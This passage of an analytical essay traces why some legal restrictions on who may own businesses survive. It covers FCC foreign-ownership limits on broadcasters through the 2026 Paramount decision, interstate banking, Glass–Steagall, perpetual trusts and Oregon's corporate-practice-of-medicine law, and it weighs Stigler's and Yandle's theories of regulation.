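As with KLM's stake in Northwest, enforcing the rule would have meant undoing a completed deal. The FCC itself had approved the purchase ten years earlier. Most of Quello's reasons were specific to Fox, so the case gave other broadcasters little to rely on, but the FCC also let Fox use the same structure to buy more stations.

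Republicans in Congress were moving to repeal the limit while the case was pending, according to The Independent. In 1996 Congress removed the restrictions on foreign officers and directors of parent companies but kept the 25% benchmark. The waiver may have helped the benchmark survive, because it gave the company with the most to gain from repeal much of what it needed.

### The first approvals of full foreign ownership

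The coalition that petitioned the FCC in 2012 exaggerated when it said the agency had never used its discretion for broadcasters, since Fox was a very large exception. But investors seem to have treated 25% as a firm limit. Media brokers told the FCC that Canadian and European banks had been interested in American stations but held back because of the limit.

Some minority groups now took the opposite position to the NAACP's in the Fox case. A council representing 31 minority and civil rights organisations argued that foreign money could help minority broadcasters buy stations, because lack of capital was their main obstacle. Senators Harry Reid and Charles Schumer supported case-by-case review, which the FCC promised in November 2013 without changing any of the percentage limits.

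Pandora, an early beneficiary, was a music-streaming company that wanted to buy a radio station in South Dakota but could not establish the citizenship of all its shareholders. In 2015 the FCC allowed it to exceed the benchmark. The next year the FCC extended to broadcasters the simpler procedures it used for telephone carriers. It also gave publicly traded companies a new way to estimate their foreign ownership, but expected private companies to know theirs in full, according to *FCC Streamlines Its Broadcast Foreign Ownership Rules* (2016).

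In February 2017 the FCC let an Australian couple, Richard and Sharon Burns, take full ownership of a group of radio stations in Alaska, Texas and Arkansas. It was the first time the agency had approved full foreign ownership of a broadcaster. The couple did not need American citizenship, which Murdoch had needed to buy stations in 1985.

### The order of January 2026

On 29 January 2026 all three commissioners approved an order that mostly turned existing practice into written rules (FCC (2026)). The proposal had attracted only three formal comments, compared with more than 13,800 for Wal-Mart's bank application.

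The FCC's order covers how to count foreign votes. Foreign money often reaches a broadcaster through a partnership, whose investors may have no formal vote in the broadcaster. Suppose a foreign pension fund supplies 10% of a partnership's money, and the partnership holds 40% of the votes in a broadcaster's parent. If the partnership agreement bars the fund from management in the way the rules require, the FCC attributes 10% of the partnership's votes to the fund, which is 4% of the parent's. Otherwise, it attributes the full 40% to the fund. These "deemed" votes measure potential influence, and the order confirms that even a deemed majority doesn't by itself prove control.

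The order also extended a procedure for correcting violations that had been open only to broadcasters with publicly traded parents. A company that discovers too much foreign ownership can avoid a penalty if the excess was beyond its control and not reasonably foreseeable. It must notify the FCC within ten days of learning of the problem, then either reduce the foreign stake or ask permission to keep it, according to Latham & Watkins' *FCC Streamlines Foreign Ownership Rules and Codifies Existing Practices* (2026). The FCC had come to accept that private companies also struggle to trace ownership through layers of investment funds.

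A broadcaster using this procedure may have to wait for other approvals. The FCC's *Media Bureau Announces Guidelines for the Processing of Certain Broadcast Applications* (2026) describes how staff will usually handle other applications while a correction is pending. They will process routine requests, such as minor technical changes, as normal. They will generally approve station sales only with conditions that limit the involvement of the unapproved investors. They will usually hold applications for new stations, major changes and licence renewals. The procedure does not apply to the 20% limit, for which companies cannot seek permission afterwards.

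### Gulf state funds and Paramount

A much larger test of the 25% benchmark came in 2026, when Paramount, which owned CBS and 28 television stations, was buying Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN, and wanted money from three Gulf governments. The FCC's *Paramount Global Seeks Foreign Ownership Declaratory Ruling Pursuant to Section 310(b)(4)* (2026) lists planned stakes of 15.1% for Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, 12.8% for Abu Dhabi's L'imad and 10.6% for the Qatar Investment Authority. The funds would have no votes, and the family of Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, would keep a majority of the votes and control of the company.

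*FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that the funds expected to own nearly 50% of the equity. The three listed stakes add up to 38.5%, so the higher figure probably includes other foreign shareholders. Paramount also asked the FCC to allow larger stakes, up to 20% for each fund and up to 100% for all foreign investors combined.

The FCC approved the stakes on 17 September and allowed total foreign equity of up to 100%. David Brown, a division chief at the agency, concluded that more capital would strengthen broadcasting. He accepted Paramount's assurance that the funds would have no say in running its stations. Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, had voted for the January order but strongly opposed this use of the agency's discretion. She argued that an investment of this size "secures influence over what gets said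 and made", and had wanted the full commission to vote. FCC staff could approve the stakes without such a vote, whereas Congress required three officials to agree unanimously before a large public retailer could issue a stablecoin.

The original lawmakers feared foreign governments more than any other investors. The strongest argument for approval is that these governments received no votes and Americans kept control, as in the Fox case. But a company that may need more money has a reason to avoid offending its largest investors, whether or not they can vote. An editor who drops a story critical of Saudi Arabia may never say why. Congress restricted bank ownership partly because biased lending is similarly hard to detect.

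A settlement with states that had sued over Paramount's merger with Warner Bros created a board meant to protect CNN and CBS News from influence by owners and shareholders. Paramount's directors appoint all five board members (Katz (2026), in *Can Paramount’s CNN and CBS News Oversight Board Actually Work?*). The merger closed on 6 October, and the combined company took the name Skydance (Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*).

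The benchmark was never likely to stop the merger. If the FCC had refused, the Ellisons and their partner RedBird Capital might just have had to provide more money themselves. CNN came within the FCC's review only because its new owner had broadcast stations. Cable channels like CNN need no broadcast licence, so this restriction would not apply if a foreign government bought a company that owned only cable channels.

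### Britain's repeal in 2003

British law barred most owners from outside the European Economic Area from holding broadcasting licences until the Communications Act 2003 removed the restriction. Ministers thought it inconsistent to admit French and German companies while excluding American and Australian ones. Critics objected that the United States was offering British companies nothing in return. In 2014 the American company Viacom bought Britain's Channel 5.

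The American statute let the FCC admit foreign investors one at a time, so the agency could help Fox without a change in the law. The British bar had no such procedure, and ministers who wanted American investment had to change the law for everyone.

The difference has other possible explanations. European owners could already buy British stations, which made the remaining bar harder to defend. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can repeal a law more easily than an American president can. Britain could also rely on its conduct rules, which require broadcasters to present news with due impartiality, and it kept a ban on licence holders controlled by political bodies. In 2021 the regulator, Ofcom, used that ban against the Chinese state channel CGTN after finding that the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled it. A comparison of two countries can't show which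 of these differences mattered most.

### Did the waiver preserve the limit or replace it?

One view is that the FCC's discretion kept the limit in place. Without that discretion, Fox would have had to restructure or persuade Congress to change the law, when Republicans already wanted repeal. The statute still sets the percentages for licence holders and their parent companies. Companies that want to exceed the benchmark must still identify their large foreign investors, and security agencies can examine the deal. The Justice Department's committee on foreign investment in telecommunications began a 120-day review of Paramount's request in June 2026 (MLex, *Paramount Global 120-day national security review started by US DOJ committee*, 2026).

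Even if discretion turned the limit into a permit requirement, as the opposing view holds, it could still restrict ownership if the authority refused some applicants or discouraged others from applying. The number of refusals would therefore be better evidence than the number of approvals, although it would miss investors who never applied because they expected to be refused.

Each view fits a different period. Until 2013 the FCC rarely let broadcasters exceed 25%, and its discretion to accommodate Fox probably protected the limit. Since then it has approved full foreign ownership of a small radio group and large state investments in the owner of a national network. By October 2026 the 25% figure mainly determined who had to ask permission, so the restriction had not held the way the airline limit had. A future FCC could become strict again without a new law, but stakes like those in Skydance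 would be as hard to reverse as Fox's were in 1995.

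## Comparable restrictions that were repealed or bypassed

The broadcasting limit weakened but stayed in the statute. Other old restrictions were repealed or bypassed. In the 1990s Congress repealed the limits on owning banks in other states and the bar on common ownership of banks and securities firms. By then, most states had already admitted outside banks, and the Federal Reserve had let banking groups into much of the securities business. Many states have abolished an old rule on how long a trust can tie up property. Investors also profit from medical practices that they cannot legally own.

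### Banks across state lines

In the early nineteenth century, American states raised money by selling bank charters, owning bank shares and taxing banks. Banks supplied more than 10% of public revenue in a dozen states. A bank with a local monopoly could pay its state more, while a bank from elsewhere paid the state no charter fee. States therefore shut out banks from other states. Many also limited where their own banks could open branches, and some allowed each bank only one office.

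Federal law later reinforced these limits. The McFadden Act of 1927 confined national banks to branches within their own state. The Douglas Amendment, part of the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, barred a holding company from buying a bank in another state unless that state's law specifically allowed it. According to Medley's *Riegle-Neal Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act of 1994*, no state had such a law at the time. This ownership restriction was part of the same statute that separates banking from commerce.

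It also let each state open its own market. Maine passed a law to do so in 1975, but no other state followed until Alaska and New York in 1982. That year Congress let holding companies from anywhere buy failed banks, regardless of state law. Between 1984 and 1988, 38 states joined regional or national arrangements under which their banks could buy one another. By 1990, 46 states admitted outside holding companies in at least some circumstances. Treasury Secretary Lloyd Bentsen said in 1993 that the country in effect already had interstate banking, but under "laws and regulations made for another time in America".

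Several bills to lift the federal limits had failed by then, partly because of opposition from small banks, which feared larger competitors, and insurers, which feared that banks would sell insurance. In 1994 the small banks won concessions that let states opt out of interstate branching and protect banks up to five years old from outside buyers. The Senate approved the final bill by 94 votes to 4, according to Voteview's *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 693*.

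The resulting Riegle–Neal Act let well-capitalised and well-managed holding companies buy banks in any state from September 1995, and merge them into a single branch network from June 1997. Only Texas and Montana opted out of the branching provisions, and both later allowed interstate branching. Congress still barred any holding company from controlling more than 10% of the nation's deposits or, in most cases, 30% of a state's.

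### Why some states deregulated sooner

In *What Drives Deregulation?* (1999), Kroszner and Strahan tested two explanations for the order in which states relaxed their restrictions on bank branching. The private-interest explanation is that the timing depends on the relative strength of the businesses that stand to win or lose. The public-interest explanation is that legislators lift a restriction once it harms the public too much.

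Small banks gained most from the restrictions because these kept out larger, more efficient competitors. If lobbying determined when states deregulated, states where small banks were important should have done so later. If the cost to the public determined the timing, those states should have deregulated earlier, because inefficient banks did more of their business.

Kroszner and Strahan modeled when each state relaxed its limits on branching within the state. They used the date of the reform that let a holding company turn the separate banks it owned or bought into branches of one bank. They did not model entry by banks from other states in the same way, because most states allowed it within a few years of each other and each state's decision depended on what other states did.

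Their data cover the 39 states that still restricted branching in 1970. They followed each state annually until it deregulated or the period ended in 1992, which gave 637 observations. All but three deregulated in that time.

They used a hazard model, a method that medical researchers also use to study survival. The hazard is the likelihood that a state deregulates in a particular year, given that it has not yet done so. The model has the form:

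hazard in year t = p × t^(p − 1) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

t is the number of years since 1970. Each x is a characteristic of the state, such as small banks' share of banking assets, and the matching b measures how much that characteristic speeds or slows reform. If p is greater than 1, the likelihood of reform rises over time even in a state whose characteristics stay the same.

Kroszner and Strahan converted their estimates into expected waiting times. The average wait was 15.8 years, so a characteristic that lengthened it by 30% added about 4.7 years. The table shows the effect of raising each characteristic by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation.

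| Characteristic of the state | Effect on expected wait | Private-interest prediction | Public-interest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small banks' share of banking assets | 30% longer (4.7 years) | Longer | Shorter |
| Small banks' capital ratio relative to large banks' | 15% longer (2.4 years) | Longer | Longer |
| Relative size of the insurance industry, where banks could sell insurance | 22% longer (3.5 years) | Longer | Shorter |
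| Small firms' share of all businesses | 18% shorter (about 3 years) | Shorter | Shorter |

The results for small banks' market share and for insurance fit the private-interest explanation and contradict the public-interest one. Both explanations predict earlier reform in states with many small firms, which depended on banks for credit and stood to gain from competition between them. If legislators were responding to costs borne by the public, high loan prices should have hastened reform, but they had no measurable effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in Democrats' share of control of the state government delayed reform by about two years.

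The evidence on insurance is fragile, because the effect largely disappeared when Kroszner and Strahan controlled for regional differences. The effect of small banks' market share was more robust, but it came mainly from differences between states rather than changes within them, so some other lasting difference between those states could explain part of it.

A vote in Congress suggests that similar interests shaped the interstate rules. In November 1991 the House of Representatives voted 210 to 208 for an amendment allowing interstate branching, although the bill it belonged to later failed. Representatives were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the amendment when small banks' market share in their state was one standard deviation higher.

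Kroszner and Strahan point to technology to explain why restrictions that had barely changed since the Depression began to fall in the 1970s. Cash machines, which numbered about 61,000 by 1985, let customers use a bank without living near a branch, as did banking by post and telephone. Credit scoring let a distant bank judge a borrower from standard data, which reduced the advantage of a local banker who knew the town. Protection from outside competitors was now worth less to small banks, while large banks had more to gain by entering their markets. Small banks' share of banking assets had already fallen from 24% in 1960 to 18% in 1970, and it was 8% by 1995.

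The statistical model doesn't test this explanation directly, since the new technology reached every state at about the same time. Reform became increasingly likely after 1970, which is consistent with the explanation, but Kroszner and Strahan acknowledge that a general turn of opinion against regulation could have produced the same pattern.

### Banks and securities firms

In the 1920s, large American banks owned affiliates that sold shares and bonds to the public. Senate investigators later found that some affiliates had sold their own unwanted securities to their banks' depositors. Congress responded with four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, which are usually called the Glass–Steagall Act. Section 20 barred banks in the Federal Reserve System from affiliating with any company "engaged principally" in dealing in securities or underwriting them, which means buying them from the issuer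 and reselling them to investors. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* recounts, J.P. Morgan & Co. had to split up; the bank kept the name, and some of its partners founded the securities firm Morgan Stanley.

The phrase "engaged principally" implied that a bank could own a company that did a little underwriting. In 1987 the Federal Reserve relied on it to approve securities subsidiaries for three banking groups, including J.P. Morgan. The Federal Reserve capped the share of a subsidiary's revenue that could come from "ineligible" securities, those that a bank could not underwrite or deal in itself. According to GAO, it also added conduct rules, known as firewalls, to protect the insured bank from the subsidiary's risks.

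The limit started at 5%, rose to 10% in 1989, and reached 25% under the Federal Reserve's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996). Income from government bonds was not ineligible but counted towards total revenue, so a subsidiary could do more restricted business by also trading more government bonds. The table shows how much other revenue a subsidiary needed in order to earn $100 million from ineligible securities.

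| Limit took effect | Maximum share of revenue | Other revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 5% | $1.9 billion |
| 1989 | 10% | $900 million |
| 1997 | 25% | $300 million |

The Federal Reserve argued that the 10% limit had become stricter than intended. The subsidiaries could now handle riskier securities, which paid higher fees, while brokerage commissions had fallen, so a subsidiary's ineligible revenue could rise as a share of the total even if its mix of activities stayed the same. The Federal Reserve also cited research that undermined the original case for the Act. In one study, Kroszner and the economist Raghuram Rajan found that securities underwritten by bank affiliates in the 1920s had performed better than comparable ones from independent firms.

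Of the 42 comments on the 25% limit, 34 were in favour. Banks generally supported it, and securities firms generally opposed it. The Securities Industry Association warned that banks would have little reason to support a broader reform if they could get much of what they wanted from a regulator. Seven of the association's members wrote to disagree.

The association had already lost in court when the Second Circuit upheld the 1987 approvals, deferring to the Federal Reserve's reading of an ambiguous statute. The court also struck down a separate cap on each subsidiary's market share, which left the restriction weaker than the Federal Reserve had made it.

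### The Citicorp–Travelers merger

In April 1998 the banking group Citicorp announced a $70 billion merger with Travelers, which owned insurance companies and the securities firm Salomon Smith Barney. The securities business was no longer much of an obstacle. The Federal Reserve had doubted in 1996 that the largest investment banks would meet the 25% limit, but Salomon Smith Barney already did, according to *Federal Reserve Approves Merger of Travelers and Citicorp* (1998) by the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett. In a memo that April, the firm had described Glass–Steagall as already "repealed (and not merely weakened) by regulatory interpretation".

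Insurance was a bigger problem, because the Bank Holding Company Act barred bank owners from most insurance business. But the Act gave a new bank holding company two years to dispose of businesses it could not keep, and the Federal Reserve could extend that by up to three years. The Federal Reserve (1998) approved the merger on condition that the combined company, Citigroup, comply within two years. The businesses that did not comply made up less than 15% of Citigroup's assets and less than 20% of its revenue.

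Simpson Thacher & Bartlett pointed out that the Federal Reserve could have demanded a specific plan for selling the insurance businesses but accepted a general commitment. In 1985 the Fed had refused to let Citibank underwrite property and casualty insurance, even outside the United States, because the business was too risky. One banking lawyer complained that Congress had meant the two years for an orderly sale of forbidden businesses, "not warehousing them in hopes that the law would change".

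Congress changed the law after large banks had campaigned for about 20 years to own securities firms and insurers freely, according to Wilmarth's *Was Glass-Steagall’s Demise Both Inevitable and Unimportant?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Securities firms and insurers dropped their resistance and joined the campaign in 1997 and 1998. The merger that created Citigroup then left Congress to choose between changing the law and making the company break up within five years. Wilmarth puts the campaign's spending on lobbying and political contributions at $300 million.

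An early version of the repeal bill passed the House in May 1998 by a single vote, and several large banks opposed it because they disliked its rules on selling insurance. In November 1999 the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act repealed section 20 and a related ban on shared directors and managers, but kept the rule against securities firms taking deposits. By October 2000 less than 2% of Citigroup's assets were in activities it still had to give up, according to Insurance Journal (2000), and the Federal Reserve gave the company another year to do so.

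Wilmarth and the legal scholar Paul Mahoney disagree about whether repeal was inevitable. Mahoney argues that inflation and new financial products had made the separation unworkable. When market interest rates rose in the 1970s, a legal cap stopped banks from matching them, and savers moved to money market funds, which securities firms could use to offer something very like a bank account. Wilmarth replies that regulators chose to allow this. In his view, the Justice Department could have treated funds with cheque-writing as illegal deposits, and Congress could have lifted the interest rate cap without letting other firms imitate banks.

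The record supports Wilmarth's claim that officials had choices, since no market force required the Federal Reserve to raise its limit from 5% to 25%. But it can't show that a stricter policy would have lasted, because banks were losing deposits and would have kept lobbying for other business. Demand for full integration may also have been narrower than the campaign suggested. Mahon notes in *Financial Services Modernization Act of 1999 (Gramm-Leach-Bliley)* that most of the big Wall Street investment banks did not adopt the new combined structure before the 2007–08 financial crisis.

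### Trusts without an end date

In a trust, a trustee holds and manages property for other people, following instructions from the person who set the trust up. The rule against perpetuities, which American states inherited from English law, limits how long those instructions can tie up the property. Under the traditional rule, the question of who finally gets the property must be settled within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the trust took effect.

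Suppose a woman dies in 1950 and leaves $1 million in trust for her descendants. Her newborn grandson outlives everyone else in the family who was alive in 1950 and dies in 2030. Under the rule against perpetuities, her will can keep the money in trust until 2051, 21 years after his death. It must then go to people who can spend it or give it away as they like. Without the rule, a trustee could still be following her instructions in 2151, for the benefit of people whose grandparents she never met.

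The rule against perpetuities limits how long the dead can control property, though it doesn't restrict who may own a business. Perpetual trusts are the closest precedent for assets that run on instructions with no living owner in charge. The trustee has legal title but must obey the instructions, and the beneficiaries receive money but usually can't rewrite the terms by themselves. Even so, the trustee is a person or company that a court can question, order to pay damages, or replace.

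Only three states had abolished the rule against perpetuities before 1986, according to *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2008). That year Congress introduced a tax on wealth that passes to grandchildren and later generations, but exempted a certain amount from each donor. A trust funded within the exemption could support one generation after another without paying the tax. Because the rule limited how long such a trust could last, a state could attract wealthy families' trusts by abolishing it. Families didn't need to move, since they could hire a trustee in a state without the rule even if their own state kept it.

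*Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2005) used the annual reports that banks and other institutional trustees file with federal authorities to estimate how much trust money moved to states that abolished the rule. Abolition increased a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion on average through 2003, when the average state had roughly $19 billion. Seventeen states abolished the rule during the study period, which implies that about $100 billion moved. The average account also grew by about $200,000, which suggests that the new business came from richer families.

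The figure leaves out trusts run by private individuals, who do not file these reports. The researchers also inferred it from state totals and did not follow particular trusts from one state to another. But the timing supports their account, because they found no evidence that states gained trust business by abolishing the rule before the 1986 tax. Families seem to have wanted the tax saving more than permanent control.

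States that taxed the income of incoming trusts gained no observable business from abolition, so a state could attract the money only by giving up the most direct way to tax it. Local trust companies, banks and lawyers had more to gain than state treasuries. George Bearup, a lawyer at a trust company, said that banks seeking trust business led the repeal movement, along with wealthy families who wanted the tax exemption (Nonprofit Quarterly).

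By the end of 2005, 21 states had abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts. The Nation's *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and Wealth Tax-Free* later counted 28 states that let trusts last forever or nearly so. The rule is still law in other states, but families there can bypass it if they can afford to hire a trustee in a state without it.

### Companies behind medical practices

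In 1947 Oregon's supreme court ruled that corporations could not own medical practices, practise medicine or employ doctors. Most states have some form of this ban, according to the National Law Review. It has a similar purpose to the ban on non-lawyers owning law firms. The Oregon Legislature (2025) described a conflict between the economic demands on a for-profit company and the needs of patients.

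The ban had exceptions from the start or gained them later. In Oregon, doctors need to own only a majority of a practice, and the requirement does not apply to hospitals or certain rural clinics. But the main way around the ban is the management services organisation (MSO), a structure that investors later used with law firms.

In the usual medical version, a doctor friendly to the MSO's investors owns the practice. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Oregon Enacts SB 951 Targeting MSO Influence and Healthcare Practitioner Noncompetes* explains that contracts and relationships align the practice with the MSO while leaving clinical decisions to the practice. If that doctor also works for the MSO, the practice is unlikely to refuse what the MSO wants. Clinical and business decisions are also hard to separate. A company that sets the appointment schedule influences how long a doctor spends with each patient,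 even if it never gives medical advice.

Legislative staff in Oregon cited "A Doctrine in Name Only", a 2023 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to the Oregon Legislature's summary, the article concluded that people who were not doctors had found ways to own and control practices despite the ban. This is a judgement about what the structure makes possible and does not measure how much of American medicine has adopted it. Oregon's lawmakers still considered the finding serious enough to rewrite a 78-year-old restriction.

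Oregon's governor signed Senate Bill 951 on 9 June 2025. The law restricts MSOs' control over medical practices and limits people's ability to hold positions in both an MSO and a practice it manages. One version of the bill would also have let practices and doctors sue for losses caused by violations. Epstein Becker Green's *Oregon SB 951 Regulating the Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2025) called the law the strictest in the country, but noted that legislators were already close to passing amendments to it.

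The main restrictions in Oregon's corporate practice of medicine law took effect on 1 January 2026 for structures created after the signing. Existing ones have until 1 January 2029, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Oregon Enacts Expansive Corporate Practice of Medicine Bill* (2025). The delay gives doctors and investors time to reorganise without disrupting care, but also more than three years to seek changes to the law. Citigroup took less than two years to get the law changed in its own case.

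### What these failures have in common

Someone could repeal or bypass each restriction without the consent of the people who wanted to keep it. A single state could admit outside banks or abolish its limit on trusts. The Federal Reserve could reinterpret two words in a statute, and a doctor and an investor could sign a contract.

Once some states or firms had escaped a restriction, competition tended to push others to follow. States that joined a regional banking arrangement gained access to the other member states for their own banks. A state that kept the rule against perpetuities risked losing trust business to its neighbours. After the first three banking groups won approval for securities subsidiaries, others applied, and there were 41 such subsidiaries by the end of 1996.

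The restrictions also lacked strong and reliable defenders by the time they were repealed or bypassed. Small banks were losing market share and settled for concessions. Securities firms sued to protect Glass–Steagall in the 1980s, then lobbied for its repeal in the 1990s. The rule against perpetuities mainly benefits future generations, who can't lobby. Doctors may want independence from investors, but some can make a lot of money by selling to an MSO.

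Most of these gaps were old. The Douglas Amendment had allowed states to admit outside banks since 1956, and the words "engaged principally" had been law for 54 years before anyone used them to allow securities subsidiaries. States could always have abolished the rule against perpetuities, but before the 1986 tax they had little business to win by doing so. These restrictions had lasted for decades partly because getting around them wasn't yet worth the trouble.

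## Which features explain why some restrictions lasted

The restrictions that failed had unreliable defenders, and outsiders could get around the restrictions without anyone's consent. These weaknesses explain the failures only if the surviving restrictions lacked them. The table therefore scores eight restrictions on seven features that might affect whether a restriction lasts. The scores cover roughly the last decade before repeal for the two restrictions that Congress repealed, and recent decades for the others.

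### Eight restrictions compared

| Who or what the law restricts | Outcome and date | Organised group gains from the limit | Excluded party needs a licence | A body closes gaps | One jurisdiction cannot undo it for others | Outsiders can check the test | Waiver procedure | Satisfying substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial owners of banks | Held (September 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
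| Non-lawyer owners of law firms | Held in nearly every state (August 2026) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Foreign owners of airlines | Held (June 2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Foreign owners of broadcasters | Weakened into a permit requirement (October 2026) | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Out-of-state owners of banks | Repealed (1994) | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
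| Common owners of banks and securities firms | Repealed (1999) | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Trusts without an end date | Repealed in many states, bypassed elsewhere (2005) | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Investors in medical practices | Bypassed (2025) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |

Community bankers, lawyers and airline unions all benefit from keeping outsiders out of their industries, and have campaigned for years to do so. Small banks also opposed interstate banking, but they were losing market share and eventually settled for concessions. Securities firms defended their separation from banks until 1997, then began lobbying for repeal. Some doctors want to stay independent, while others want to sell their practices. Broadcasters themselves asked for easier access to foreign money. The future generations who benefit from the rule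 against perpetuities can't lobby for it.

The restrictions differ in whether the restricted party needs official permission to act. A retailer can't offer insured deposits without a bank charter, and a foreign investor can't run an American airline without a certificate. Banking groups needed the Federal Reserve's approval to open securities subsidiaries. Investors who back licensed lawyers and doctors don't need licences themselves. A broadcaster needs a licence for a television station but not for a cable channel. An out-of-state bank needed permission to buy a local bank, but could reach some customers by post or telephone without it. Nobody needs a licence to set up a family trust.

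Congress has repeatedly closed gaps in the bank ownership rule, though not the one for industrial loan companies (ILCs). It also blocked a looser test of airline control. Several states have restricted new ways of investing in law firms. The FCC and the Federal Reserve instead loosened restrictions, with the FCC allowing more foreign investors in broadcasting and the Federal Reserve allowing more securities business. States opened their own banking markets and abolished their limits on trusts. Oregon tightened its rule on medical practices in 2025, but only after investors had used management companies for years.

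No state can repeal the federal rules on airlines, broadcasters or securities affiliates. Utah can charter an industrial loan company (ILC), but the bank still needs federal insurance. A medical practice must follow the law of the state where it treats patients, so a lenient state can't open practices elsewhere to investors. Arizona's law firms can recruit clients nationally, but lawyers in other states must follow their own states' rules. A state that admitted outside banks gave its neighbours a reason to follow, although it couldn't open their markets itself. The limit on trusts was the easiest to undo, because a family could hire a trustee in another state.

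It is easy to check whether a bank's owner makes cars, or whether its headquarters are in another state. An airline's foreign votes can be counted, but foreign control may depend on private contracts, which also make it hard to tell who controls a law firm or medical practice. Some broadcasters can't establish their own shareholders' nationality. The cap on securities revenue was a precise number, but outsiders needed detailed accounts to check it. Family trusts are usually private.

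The FCC can approve larger foreign stakes, and the Federal Reserve approved securities subsidiaries one banking group at a time. The FDIC decides applications from industrial loan companies individually, but only within an exemption that Congress wrote. From 1982, out-of-state companies could buy failed banks despite the limits on interstate ownership. No official can waive the 25% limit on foreign voting stakes in airlines, and most states have no procedure for exempting individual law firms, medical practices or trusts from their restrictions.

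Alliances give foreign airlines much of what they want, management companies let investors profit from medicine, and out-of-state trustees give families exactly the trust they want. Other substitutes are less complete. A retailer can work with a partner bank but can't fund itself with that bank's deposits. Investors can lend to law firms but can't openly share their fees. A streaming service can reach viewers but doesn't provide a network of stations. Banking by post couldn't replace branches, and banks' securities subsidiaries had to stay below a revenue cap.

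### Which features match the outcomes

Only two features separate the three restrictions that held from the five that didn't: an organised group that gains from the limit, and a body willing to close gaps in it. The three that held score "yes" on both features, and none of the other five scores "yes" on either.

The fact that Congress kept closing gaps in a restriction explains less than it seems to about why the restriction lasted, because a restriction maintained this way will almost by definition keep governing most of its field. It is more useful to ask why Congress closed the gaps, and pressure from an organised group is a likely reason.

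A licence requirement gives officials the power to exclude someone, but they may choose not to use it. The Federal Reserve could have kept banks out of the securities business and chose not to. A clear test wasn't enough either, since the limits on interstate banking had one of the clearest and still failed. Waiver procedures show no consistent pattern. Two of the restrictions that failed had them, but the limits on trusts and medical practices failed without them.

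A substitute's effect on a restriction depends on whether it provides what the restriction forbids. An airline alliance reduces foreign interest in owning U.S. airlines but leaves American managers in charge, whereas an out-of-state trustee provides what the rule against perpetuities forbids.

### Protection of incumbents

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. In his account, an industry with political influence often prefers limits on new competitors to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would take a share of it. The public seldom resists, because each customer loses too little for learning about the rule and fighting it to be worth the effort.

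An industry still has to organise to win a favourable law. All its members benefit from the law, including those who paid nothing towards the lobbying, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. According to the economics publication ProMarket (2021), Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson to conclude that compact groups of producers overcome this problem better than scattered consumers do.

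The theory predicts that a restriction will last while a well-organised group profits from it, and will be at risk once that group shrinks or finds a better opportunity. This fits the table well. Securities firms are the clearest example, because Congress repealed the restriction soon after they stopped defending it. Airlines fit less well, because in 2003 labour groups defended the limit while most major airlines wanted it loosened. Stigler's theory covers occupations as well as industries, which makes it harder to disprove, because after any outcome someone can usually find a group that benefited and call it well organised.

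Stigler tried to measure political strength independently. He took eleven licensed occupations and tested whether states had licensed them earlier where their members made up a larger share of the workforce or were more concentrated in large cities. Nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, but he called the results "not robust". For pharmacists, neither measure had a clear effect. Another limitation is that the study concerned when states adopted licensing, which may have different causes from how long a restriction lasts.

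Later economists have qualified Stigler's theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) says that Sam Peltzman keeps Stigler's broader insight but accepts that a rule can benefit the public and still protect large firms from smaller rivals. Another ProMarket essay, written fifty years after Stigler's article, lists five main weaknesses in the article, the first of which is that it overclaims.

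### Moral and commercial allies

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, offers a theory in which public arguments matter too. His example is laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they oppose drinking, which gives the laws a respectable justification. Bootleggers support them because they profit from selling more illegal alcohol when legal sellers are shut. Regulators are content because the rule is easy to administer.

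On this theory, a restriction is safest when it has both kinds of supporter, as the three restrictions that lasted do. Community bankers feared competition from Wal-Mart and could point to the public cost of a failed bank. Plaintiffs' lawyers compete with investor-owned firms and also argue for professional independence. Airline unions want to protect jobs, and the armed forces rely on the airlines in emergencies.

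The limit on foreign ownership of broadcasters had a strong public argument behind it, the fear of foreign propaganda, but few companies still profited from it. Its weakening suggests that a good argument can't preserve a restriction without commercial support. It is harder to test whether commercial support is enough by itself. Small banks had a commercial interest in the limits on interstate banking, but they were losing influence while the public case for the limits was also losing force, so Stigler and Yandle would both expect repeal.

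Yandle also lists changes that can turn a rule's beneficiaries against it, including new technology, population shifts and rising costs. In 1983 he thought electronic payments and high interest rates had already made the old structure of banking regulation obsolete. Congress later repealed the limits on interstate banking and securities affiliates, as he might have expected. But it kept the ban on commercial companies owning banks, so technology alone can't have determined which restrictions lasted.

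### Lasting public purpose

Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* describes the older view that Stigler attacked, in which governments regulate to serve the public by correcting market failures. On that view, a restriction that prevents a real harm should last until the harm disappears or lawmakers find a better remedy.

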